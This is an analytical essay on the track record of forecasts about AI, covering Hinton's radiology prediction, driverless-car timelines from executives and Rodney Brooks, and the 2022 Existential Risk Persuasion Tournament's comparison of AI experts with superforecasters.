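AI has not yet halved reading time in most hospitals, partly because the approved products are narrow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI systems for radiology, but most detect a single finding. About 60 percent of the systems are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. In Britain, 75 percent of radiology departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload.

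The FDA also treats software that assists a doctor differently from software that works alone. An assistive product only has to match products already on the market. An autonomous one must also recognise and reject any image it cannot handle, such as a blurred one. One system that met this requirement, IDx-DR, screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, but only in adults who haven't already been diagnosed with it. Developers who retrain an approved system have to get approval again, which keeps hospital software behind the best available models.

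Someone also has to pay for mistakes, and diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Insurers worry that a fault in widely used software could harm many patients at once, and many policies now cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The company behind IDx-DR had to offer clinics its own liability cover.

Payment rules can also speed up adoption, even of software that does not help. The FDA approved early computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010 doctors used it for about 74 percent of American mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies and did not find more cancer. An expert who correctly judged the software to be poor might have wrongly forecast that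 few hospitals would use it.

Doctors also order more scans when scans become cheaper and faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more with CT scans within a year. Many American hospitals went digital in the same period. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, while radiologists kept their jobs and read more scans.

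Some hospital leaders think regulation is now the main obstacle. AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disagrees, but it quotes the head of New York's public hospitals as saying they could already replace many radiologists with AI. If these leaders are right, a change in the law could affect jobs much faster than the last ten years would suggest, though hospitals would still need someone to advise surgeons or carry out procedures.

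### Was Hinton wrong or just early?

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another interview, in which he said he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years would move the date to about 2031.

Hinton was more critical of himself in June 2026. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview with the podcast Big Technology, he called his forecast "a bad prediction" for two main reasons. He had not realised that demand for scans would grow as they became cheaper to interpret, and he had not known what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and had found work just reading scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually,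 but does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

Knowable Magazine argues that Hinton's mistake about the job market should not obscure how well he foresaw the technology. That is fair to his forecast of AI's capabilities, especially if judged by his ten-year date. But it does not justify his advice, because a student choosing a career in 2016 needed to know when the jobs would disappear, and they have not disappeared yet.

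Hinton's confidence made the error worse. He gave no probability, but if "completely obvious" meant 95 percent, his five-year forecast would get a Brier score of 0.90, where the worst possible score is 1. He told the Toronto audience that he had already said the same thing at a hospital and that it was badly received, so he had a warning.

### Did anyone forecast better?

The economist Joshua Gans says he found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He and his co-authors then studied what radiologists do for their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, and concluded that people would still have five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term. These included choosing which scan to take, interpreting the software's output and overruling it when necessary. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles, and gave no dates or numbers, so nobody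 can score their forecast as strictly as Hinton's.

Matthew Callstrom, the Mayo Clinic's head of radiology, told Lohr that radiologists there had also doubted that AI would replace them, because they knew how hard the work was. People often remember their old opinions as more accurate than they were, but the clinic did keep hiring radiologists while it built up an AI team of 40.

Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe* reports the Royal College of Radiologists' forecast that Britain's shortage of radiologists would reach 44 percent by 2025 without more trainees and better staff retention. The college's figure for 2025 was 32 percent. The forecast was too high, though it assumed nothing would be done and the method has since changed. It was still a far better guide to how many doctors to train than Hinton's forecast.

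John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette for its article *Premature Autopsy* that the people making such predictions understood computer vision but not radiology. This fits claim 3, that technical skill helps people forecast what AI will be able to do but not how it will be adopted, because Hinton's forecast was much more accurate about the technology than about radiologists' jobs.

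One forecast cannot establish that claim, or show that Hinton's skill made him less accurate. People remember this forecast because it failed so publicly, and nobody asked a group of less accomplished AI researchers the same question in 2016. Medical expertise did not guarantee a better forecast either. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) reports that Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and prominent commentator on health policy, predicted in 2017 that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work.

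## Engineers' forecasts of driverless cars

Unlike Hinton, who was forecasting the future of someone else's job, most of the people who forecast driverless cars were building them, so ignorance of the product can't explain why so many of their dates were years too early. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was at least as skilled, forecast much more accurately.

Sergey Brin, a computer scientist who co-founded Google, oversaw its driverless-car project, which became Waymo in 2016. Chris Urmson led the project's engineering. He had earlier been technical director of the university team that won DARPA's 2007 race for driverless cars in city traffic. Elon Musk runs Tesla, which sells software that it says will one day drive its customers' cars. He studied physics and economics, not AI. Brooks once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. He now sells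 warehouse robots and has no driverless car to promote, but he has a reputation as a sceptic to defend.

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after the first demonstration. He gave most of his forecasts as the earliest year something could happen, and promised to score them every January until 2050.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
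|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience driverless cars within a number of years "you can count on one hand" | 2017 | Partly right: selected families in Phoenix got rides in 2017, but with a safety driver |
| Urmson, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence in four and a half years; his team is "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Late 2019 | Wrong |
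| Musk, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2019 | "autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Wrong: paid rides began in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | No earlier than 2021 | Nearly right: Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
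| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Probably right: Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | No earlier than 2032 | Too late: San Francisco had roughly this in 2024 |

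Urmson's forecast was partly a pledge to his team, and he soon became more careful. In March 2016 he told an audience in Austin that driverless cars might take three years or thirty, and that the answer was a bit of both because they would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. He made this excellent forecast with the same knowledge he had when he made the earlier one.

Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that none had come true. He chose the forecasts himself and may have left out better ones. Even so, all 18 were too early, whereas the surveyed researchers' errors about laundry and essays went in both directions. Adding several years to each executive's date would have made the forecasts more accurate.

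### Rare situations

Engineers got cars to handle ordinary driving quite early. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and a 2012 ride in one of Google's cars on a Californian highway. Unusual situations were harder, because driving software learns largely from examples, and few examples show something like an overturned double trailer. Brooks (2025) describes a Waymo that pulled in behind a parked truck with green cones around it and waited there for a long time. He suspects the car would have coped better with orange cones.

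A very good self-driving system may still need a driver. Suppose a car meets ten situations a mile that require a decision, such as a junction or a cyclist, and handles 99.9 percent of them correctly (both figures are invented). It fails once in 1,000 situations, or once every 100 miles. Such a car would be useful with a person at the wheel but dangerous without one. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At one failure every 100 miles, they would have failed about 3,600 times a day.

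Most of those failures would only hold up traffic. But if one in a hundred caused a crash, each car would crash every 10,000 miles, while American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles. To match them, the car would have to handle 99.998 percent of situations, which means cutting its failures by a factor of 50. Progress also slows, because once engineers have fixed the common failures, they must drive much further to find each rare one.

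Demonstrations hide infrequent failures. A car that fails on average once every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration without a failure about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An engineer who has taken many such rides may feel that the product is almost finished.

Waymo avoids part of the problem by having staff help its cars remotely. They look at the camera images and tell a car, for example, to steer around a truck that isn't going to move. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in California stopped for such help 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. If a car meets ten situations a mile, which is an invented figure, the software handled about 99.95 percent of them alone.

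Remote help works only if the cars do not all need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Human drivers mostly treated the dark lights as stop signs. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the remote staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions.

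### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Even a company with a safe car needs a very long time to prove it. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, a tester needs the chance of driving n miles without a death to be no more than 5 percent when r is the human rate. That requires n = 3.0 / r, or 250 million miles without a death. One death, even through bad luck, raises the requirement to about 400 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than eleven years to cover 250 million miles. In January 2025, Brooks quoted an industry association's figure of only 70 million miles for all companies' autonomous vehicles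 combined.

Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers is far harder. Separating the two death rates by two standard errors takes about 6.7 billion miles, which Waymo's Californian fleet would need fifty years to drive at its present pace. A major software update also weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles were driven with the old software.

Companies can get an answer sooner by counting less serious crashes, which are much more common. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious crashes (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its collision rate in California, which includes even the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in seven quarters. But gathering these numbers took a large fleet, which nobody had in the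 years for which Urmson and Musk had promised results.

### Permits, costs and accidents

Permission to operate driverless cars varies by state. Texas has allowed autonomous vehicles since 2017. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) quotes a civil engineer who thinks this is a main reason Waymo and Tesla started offering rides in Austin. California has been stricter, and Waymo needed new approval in August 2026 to expand across 18 of the state's counties.

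A driverless taxi service also has to expand city by city. Waymo maps the streets and tests its cars with specialists at the wheel before it opens anywhere new, and was about to begin this work in Germany in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

The cars were also expensive. The laser scanner on the roof of an early Google car cost about $75,000, and in 2018 Brooks called sensor prices a key sign of when services would spread. Sensors have become much cheaper, but other costs remain. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California had no passenger aboard, so the fares for each mile with a passenger had to cover almost one more mile without one.

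Insurance is a further complication, because when nobody is driving, an injured person is likely to claim against the company behind the vehicle. Cringely (2019), in *prediction 4 self driving cars wont happen this year*, says that Caterpillar's lawyers stopped it from selling a self-driving harvester in the 1990s for fear of such claims. This is one columnist's account, and liability has not stopped Waymo from running driverless cars.

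Accidents had a much more visible effect. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and in 2020 Uber sold the project to Aurora, the company Urmson founded after leaving Google.

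In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull off the road. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging, and California suspended its permits. General Motors closed the service in December 2024, after spending $10 billion on it over nearly a decade.

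Although no engineer could have predicted these particular accidents, one could have predicted that some car would eventually kill or badly injure somebody and that the company responsible might lose its permission to operate. Forecasts based on steady progress did not include this risk.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company served five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by the start of September 2026, the latter count coming from Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Estimates for August 2025 add up to a fleet of about 1,800 cars, and in June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900.

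The recall was for driving into closed construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists several similar problems, including flooded streets and school buses with their stop signs out. Waymo corrected the software and returned to the freeways, but in early November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101. On 11 November California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Rare situations still hold back the most advanced company in the business, seventeen years after Google began the project.

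The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still describes Waymo as far ahead of its rivals. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a smaller service with cars that have no steering wheel. Tesla is growing fastest, from 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November. It launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi, in Austin, and federal regulators opened an investigation a day later. In 2024, Musk said Tesla would start unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. By Brooks's count, this was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had forecast unsupervised driving for the next year. He was only about a year too early on Texas, but Tesla still has no such service in California.

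### A forecast for 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 people, including AI experts and economists. The median forecast was that autonomous vehicles would provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030.

If Americans take about 60 million ride-hailing trips a week (a rough assumption), Waymo's 500,000 were a little under 1 percent in early 2026. Twenty percent would be 12 million. The answer depends almost entirely on how fast the number of rides grows from here:

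| Growth per year from early 2026 | Rides per week in mid-2030 | Share of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 million | 5% |
| 100% | 9.5 million | 16% |
| 111% | 12 million | 20% |

Waymo's rides grew about tenfold in the two years before early 2026, so the forecast is plausible. But its rides in California in September 2026 were only 50 percent higher than a year earlier, and the third-quarter total was 3 percent lower than the second-quarter total. Much of the growth will have to come from new cities and Tesla's expansion. At Waymo's recent rate of roughly 130 rides per car each week, 12 million rides a week would require more than 90,000 cars.

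Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Scoring the 2030 forecast may therefore provide little evidence about which kind of expertise helps.

### Rodney Brooks's record

Brooks does not fit claim 2, that the most skilled researchers forecast worst. Few people have done more in robotics, and he forecast the progress of driverless taxis far better than the executives did. He took the outside view, reasoning from how slowly earlier technologies had spread. One of his examples is the newer system of internet addresses, which was supposed to replace the old one by about 2003. In 2024 the old one still carried more than half of the world's internet traffic.

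Brooks's forecasts were also easier to get right than they look. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so a forecaster can do well by choosing late dates. In 2018 he wrote that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He scores the forecast as correct but admits he was much too optimistic.

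Brooks also grades his own forecasts. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like what he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest, and that it arrived eight years sooner. He classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than an ordinary miss, because people still help the cars. In January 2025 he cited reports that they did so every one to two miles. California's figures for 2026 show a stop for help about every 200 miles. Those figures may leave out help given to moving cars, and the software may have improved since Brooks wrote, but a passenger would surely call the service a driverless taxi.

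Brooks was stricter with himself over his forecast that driverless services would not reach 50 cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counts services with remote help and still declares the forecast correct, 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15. If it triples in 2027, as it did in 2026, it will have 45, so Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

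In January 2026, Rodney Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real driverless taxi service and that its purpose-built taxi was years from realistic deployment. By November, Tesla had to some degree become such a service and deployed the taxi. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him as saying that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", a forecast that is not yet settled.

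Brooks did worse on language models. In 2018 he forecast that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this forecast, though he admits he had no idea they would be the big thing. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the forecast as he worded it has not come true. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his January 2024 warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". None came in the following two years, and firms' use of AI rose sharply.

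A year later he listed things that AI was not on the verge of doing, including eliminating coding as a job. People still work as programmers, but the leading AI companies have since handed most of their coding to AI, which his list gave readers little reason to expect. By January 2026 he was praising the rapid progress of coding assistants, though he called coding a narrow field.

He has sometimes judged his own forecasts about language too harshly. In 2018 he expected conversational agents that remember long-term context to be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he judged this too optimistic, because language models had no lasting memory of their own. But ChatGPT could already draw on a user's earlier conversations, so his original forecast was more accurate than his later assessment of it.

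By contrast, he was too optimistic about robots. He had hoped that by about 2025 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but nobody has shown one that he finds convincing. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected too much of robots and too little of language software.

Under claim 3, technical skill should improve forecasts of capability but not of adoption. Brooks's record is nearly the opposite, since he forecast the spread of driverless taxis well and the abilities of language models poorly. His career may explain both results. He has spent decades getting robots out of the laboratory and into customers' homes and factories, which taught him how long that takes, but he had not worked in the part of AI that produced language models.

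## The 2022 tournament between specialists and skilled general forecasters

To test claim 1, that AI experts forecast AI worse than non-experts do, we need to compare the two groups directly. The records of Hinton, Musk and Brooks don't allow this, but the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. On the questions scored so far, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on the AI questions, although both groups greatly underestimated progress.

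### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or threats to humanity in general. The main aim was to estimate the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and to see whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. The institute also asked shorter-term questions, including some about AI benchmarks, clean energy and nuclear weapons, so that it could check those forecasts within a few years.

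Participants forecast in four stages, as Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They worked alone, then in teams of experts or teams of superforecasters, then in mixed teams formed by merging these, and finally saw the other teams' forecasts. They could revise their answers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation and argument. The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts.

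Everyone answered the questions about catastrophes and a random selection of 45 shorter-range ones. The institute counts 172 questions in all, apparently treating each target date as a separate question. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved.

### Who counted as an AI expert

Of the 80 experts, 32 were AI experts. The institute looked for them through laboratories, university departments, organisations that work on existential risk, blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and two analysts sorted them by their publications and work history. Those chosen included well-published AI researchers from leading companies and universities. But the institute keeps participants' employers and roles confidential, so outsiders can't check how many of the 32 had built AI systems.

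Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* includes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He did not notice any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's systems, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. However, he met only a small fraction of the participants and may have missed the most technical ones.

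The experts were also an unusual group. Karger calls them a "convenience sample" and says they were probably younger than most people would expect. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on threats to humanity's survival.

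The tournament therefore tests knowledge of AI better than it tests skill in AI research. Someone who reads every important paper may forecast benchmark scores well without being able to train a model.

### Overall accuracy

Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference was not statistically significant.

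The tie counts against claim 1. Only the superforecasters were selected for past accuracy, so if expertise made people forecast worse, the experts should have lost clearly. The experts also did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may reflect effort, because tournament participants could spend months on their forecasts and discuss them with a team.

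Yet individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen.

Such questions make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the question is whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, and none does. The "no change" rule gives the event a probability of zero and gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A forecaster who says 2 percent scores 0.0004, and one who says 5 percent scores 0.0025. Both score worse than the rule, though their forecasts may be closer to the true risk. If a country had used the weapon, the rule would have received the worst possible score.

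Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to lift an average participant to around the 84th percentile. Weak evidence suggested that the medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat the rule that extends the trend. As in the key-pressing experiment, combining forecasts can't remove an error that most people share.

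### AI progress surprised both groups

The participants' forecasts about AI shared a large error. The institute compared the forecasts with results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students.

| Test | What it involves | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
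| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to medicine | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Participants finished forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. That gives these Brier scores:

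- experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84
- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

The experts were closer to the truth, but even their score was far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

If AI had missed the gold standard, both groups would have had excellent scores, 0.007 for the experts and 0.0005 for the superforecasters. The experts' forecast had the better expected score if the true chance in 2022 was above about 5.5 percent, the midpoint between the two forecasts. AI's success makes a higher figure more likely, but one event can't establish what the chance was.

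The superforecasters' error was also large by their own standards. Participants answered questions about numbers and dates with a range of values instead of a single probability. They thought the lowest number or earliest date in that range had only a 5 percent chance of being too high or too late. A forecaster who gave gold by July 2025 a 2.3 percent chance would have put even the earliest date after July 2025.

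The superforecasters may have based their outside view on the wrong set of past cases. McCluskey recalls that many of them thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Rose Hadshar, in an analysis she wrote with the institute, also lists the poor record of AI forecasts among the main arguments for expecting slow progress. But that record, like the 95 dated predictions, omits forecasts whose dates will prove too late. Recent benchmark scores gave more reason to expect fast progress. Hadshar also cautioned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extended to technical subjects such as AI.

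The experts were also closer on how much the most expensive training run for an AI model would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was about $65 million. By mid-2023, there were reports that OpenAI had spent $63 million training GPT-4. In September 2024, Karger expected both medians to prove too low.

### Do specialists simply expect more progress?

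The specialists might have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because people expect more progress in their own field. The climate technology questions help distinguish these explanations, because on those questions the specialists expected more progress and were less accurate.

| Measure | Actual figure for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
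| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the experts' forecasts were higher and therefore more accurate.

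Specialists may expect faster progress because the field attracts optimists, and because specialists may hear more about its successes than its failures. If they expect fast progress regardless of the evidence, their forecasts will be accurate only when progress is fast. Simon's forecasts for the 1960s would then be an example of the same tendency in a slower period.

The AI experts expected faster change on most of the longer-range questions too. Their median date for advanced AI, defined by the institute as having a long list of abilities, was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. Their date for an AI system having written three *New York Times* bestsellers was 2038, compared with 2050 for the superforecasters. The experts also gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or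 3 percent. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament) also finds that AI experts generally gave earlier dates for new capabilities.

The experts' benchmark forecasts also look more like general optimism than detailed knowledge. Both groups thought the QuALITY result the most likely of the four and Olympiad gold the least likely. The experts gave higher odds than the superforecasters by a broadly similar factor on every test, rather than singling out tests on which AI would do unusually well. For the MMLU result, the experts gave a probability of 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, and the superforecasters gave 7.2 percent, or odds of about 1 to 13, so the experts' odds were about 4.3 times as high. The corresponding figures were 2.7 for MATH, 3.1 for QuALITY and 4.0 for the Olympiad.

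This resembles the key-pressing experiment, where the academics did better because they estimated the general level of the scores more accurately. Estimating that level well still takes some knowledge. An AI expert in 2022 could have known that language models were improving on many tests at once as companies made them larger, which is a sound reason to raise every forecast.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from the experts being less certain, rather than expecting more progress. The tournament's original report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, found "little or no separation" between the groups' forecasts for 2030 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. In a hypothetical example, two forecasters both think a benchmark score of 70 is most likely, but the standard deviation is 10 points for one forecast and 15 for the other. If the actual score is 85, the more confident forecaster had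 given a score at least that high a 7 percent chance and the less confident one 16 percent. That difference is as large as some of those in the tournament, though both forecasters expected the same score. On hydrogen and carbon capture, by contrast, the groups' medians clearly differed.

Another possible explanation is Claim 3, that technical skill improves forecasts of capability but not of adoption. The AI tests measured what a system could do. But the amount of carbon dioxide captured in a year depends on how many plants companies build, and the cost of hydrogen depends on equipment, electricity and finance as well as chemistry. Perhaps specialists in any field forecast laboratory results well and other outcomes badly. However, the AI experts also seem to have done better on the question about training costs, which was about what companies would spend.

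The climate experts may also have lacked the relevant technical knowledge. There were only nine, and the institute had recruited them for their knowledge of climate risk, which doesn't require knowing much about the cost of the machines that make hydrogen. To separate the explanations, researchers would need questions about AI abilities that improved slowly or AI products that spread slowly. If the AI experts were still more accurate on those, general optimism could not explain their advantage.

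### How much four AI results can show

The four AI results are closely linked. Companies trained language models with more data and computing power and taught them to reason at length, and these changes improved the models' mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Anyone who underestimated language models in general was therefore likely to be wrong about all four tests.

If forecasters are well calibrated, the chance they give to a result at least as good as the actual one can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent on a single question, but should average 50 percent over many questions. The averages here were 24.6 percent for experts and 9.7 percent for superforecasters. How surprising these averages are depends on whether the tests count as separate evidence.

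| Group and average | Chance of an average this low if the tests are unrelated | Chance if they all move together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 24.6% | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 4 |
| Superforecasters, 9.7% | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. The superforecasters' forecasts still look worse than the experts' there, but a well-calibrated group could have done this badly once by chance.

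The number of AI experts behind each forecast was also small. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, which uses the tournament to estimate when AI might transform the economy, reports that only five to seven experts in the field answered some of the relevant questions. These experts were not a random sample, and even in a random sample of seven, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would miss the median of the wider group about one time in eight.

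Participants also made their final forecasts after months of discussion. On the short-range questions, the institute didn't collect enough early answers to measure how much participants changed their minds, so forecasts based only on the experts' own knowledge might have been more or less accurate than the published ones. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts did little harm to the overall forecasts because those who stayed changed their minds so little.

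The tournament provides no evidence on claim 2, that the most skilled AI experts forecast worst. The institute has not compared the AI experts' accuracy with their citations, seniority or research ability. With only 32 AI experts, some of whom answered only a few questions, such a comparison could detect only a very strong relationship. Newer panels with more participants have a better chance of detecting a relationship.

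### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the distant future than about the next few years. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The experts did better at forecasting the AI benchmarks, but that doesn't necessarily make their extinction estimate more reliable.

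Among all participants, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not rate the risks consistently higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did.

Tournament participants who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people may look mainly for evidence that supports their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. A forecast for 2100 is much less likely to embarrass the forecaster than one for 2024.

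The institute also tried to judge long-range forecasts before their outcomes were known, using reciprocal scoring. This method rewarded participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-range questions as people rewarded for predicting the truth. In the tournament, participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, but that group had only five people.

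Superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with one another's opinions rather than insight into the future.

A follow-up project looked for events by 2030 that would settle more of the disagreement about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would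 discover that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he has, their Brier scores will be about 0.83 and 0.98, almost the same as for the Olympiad.

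## Forecasts of AI solving open problems in mathematics

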